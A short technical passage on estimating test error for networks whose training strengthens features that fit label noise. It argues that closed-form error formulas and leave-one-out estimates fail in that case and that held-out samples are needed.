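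Suppose instead that there is no signal, and training strengthens whichever of the 10,000 tail features best matches the label noise. With 100 samples, that feature's correlation with the noise is about 0.39 by chance alone. Raising its variance to 1 adds about 0.12σ² to the test error, whereas the general formula, applied to the new spectrum, predicts about 0.009σ² for the same direction. The leave-one-out shortcut fails for the same reason, since the omitted label has already helped to choose the features. To estimate such a network's error, we need samples that were not used in training.
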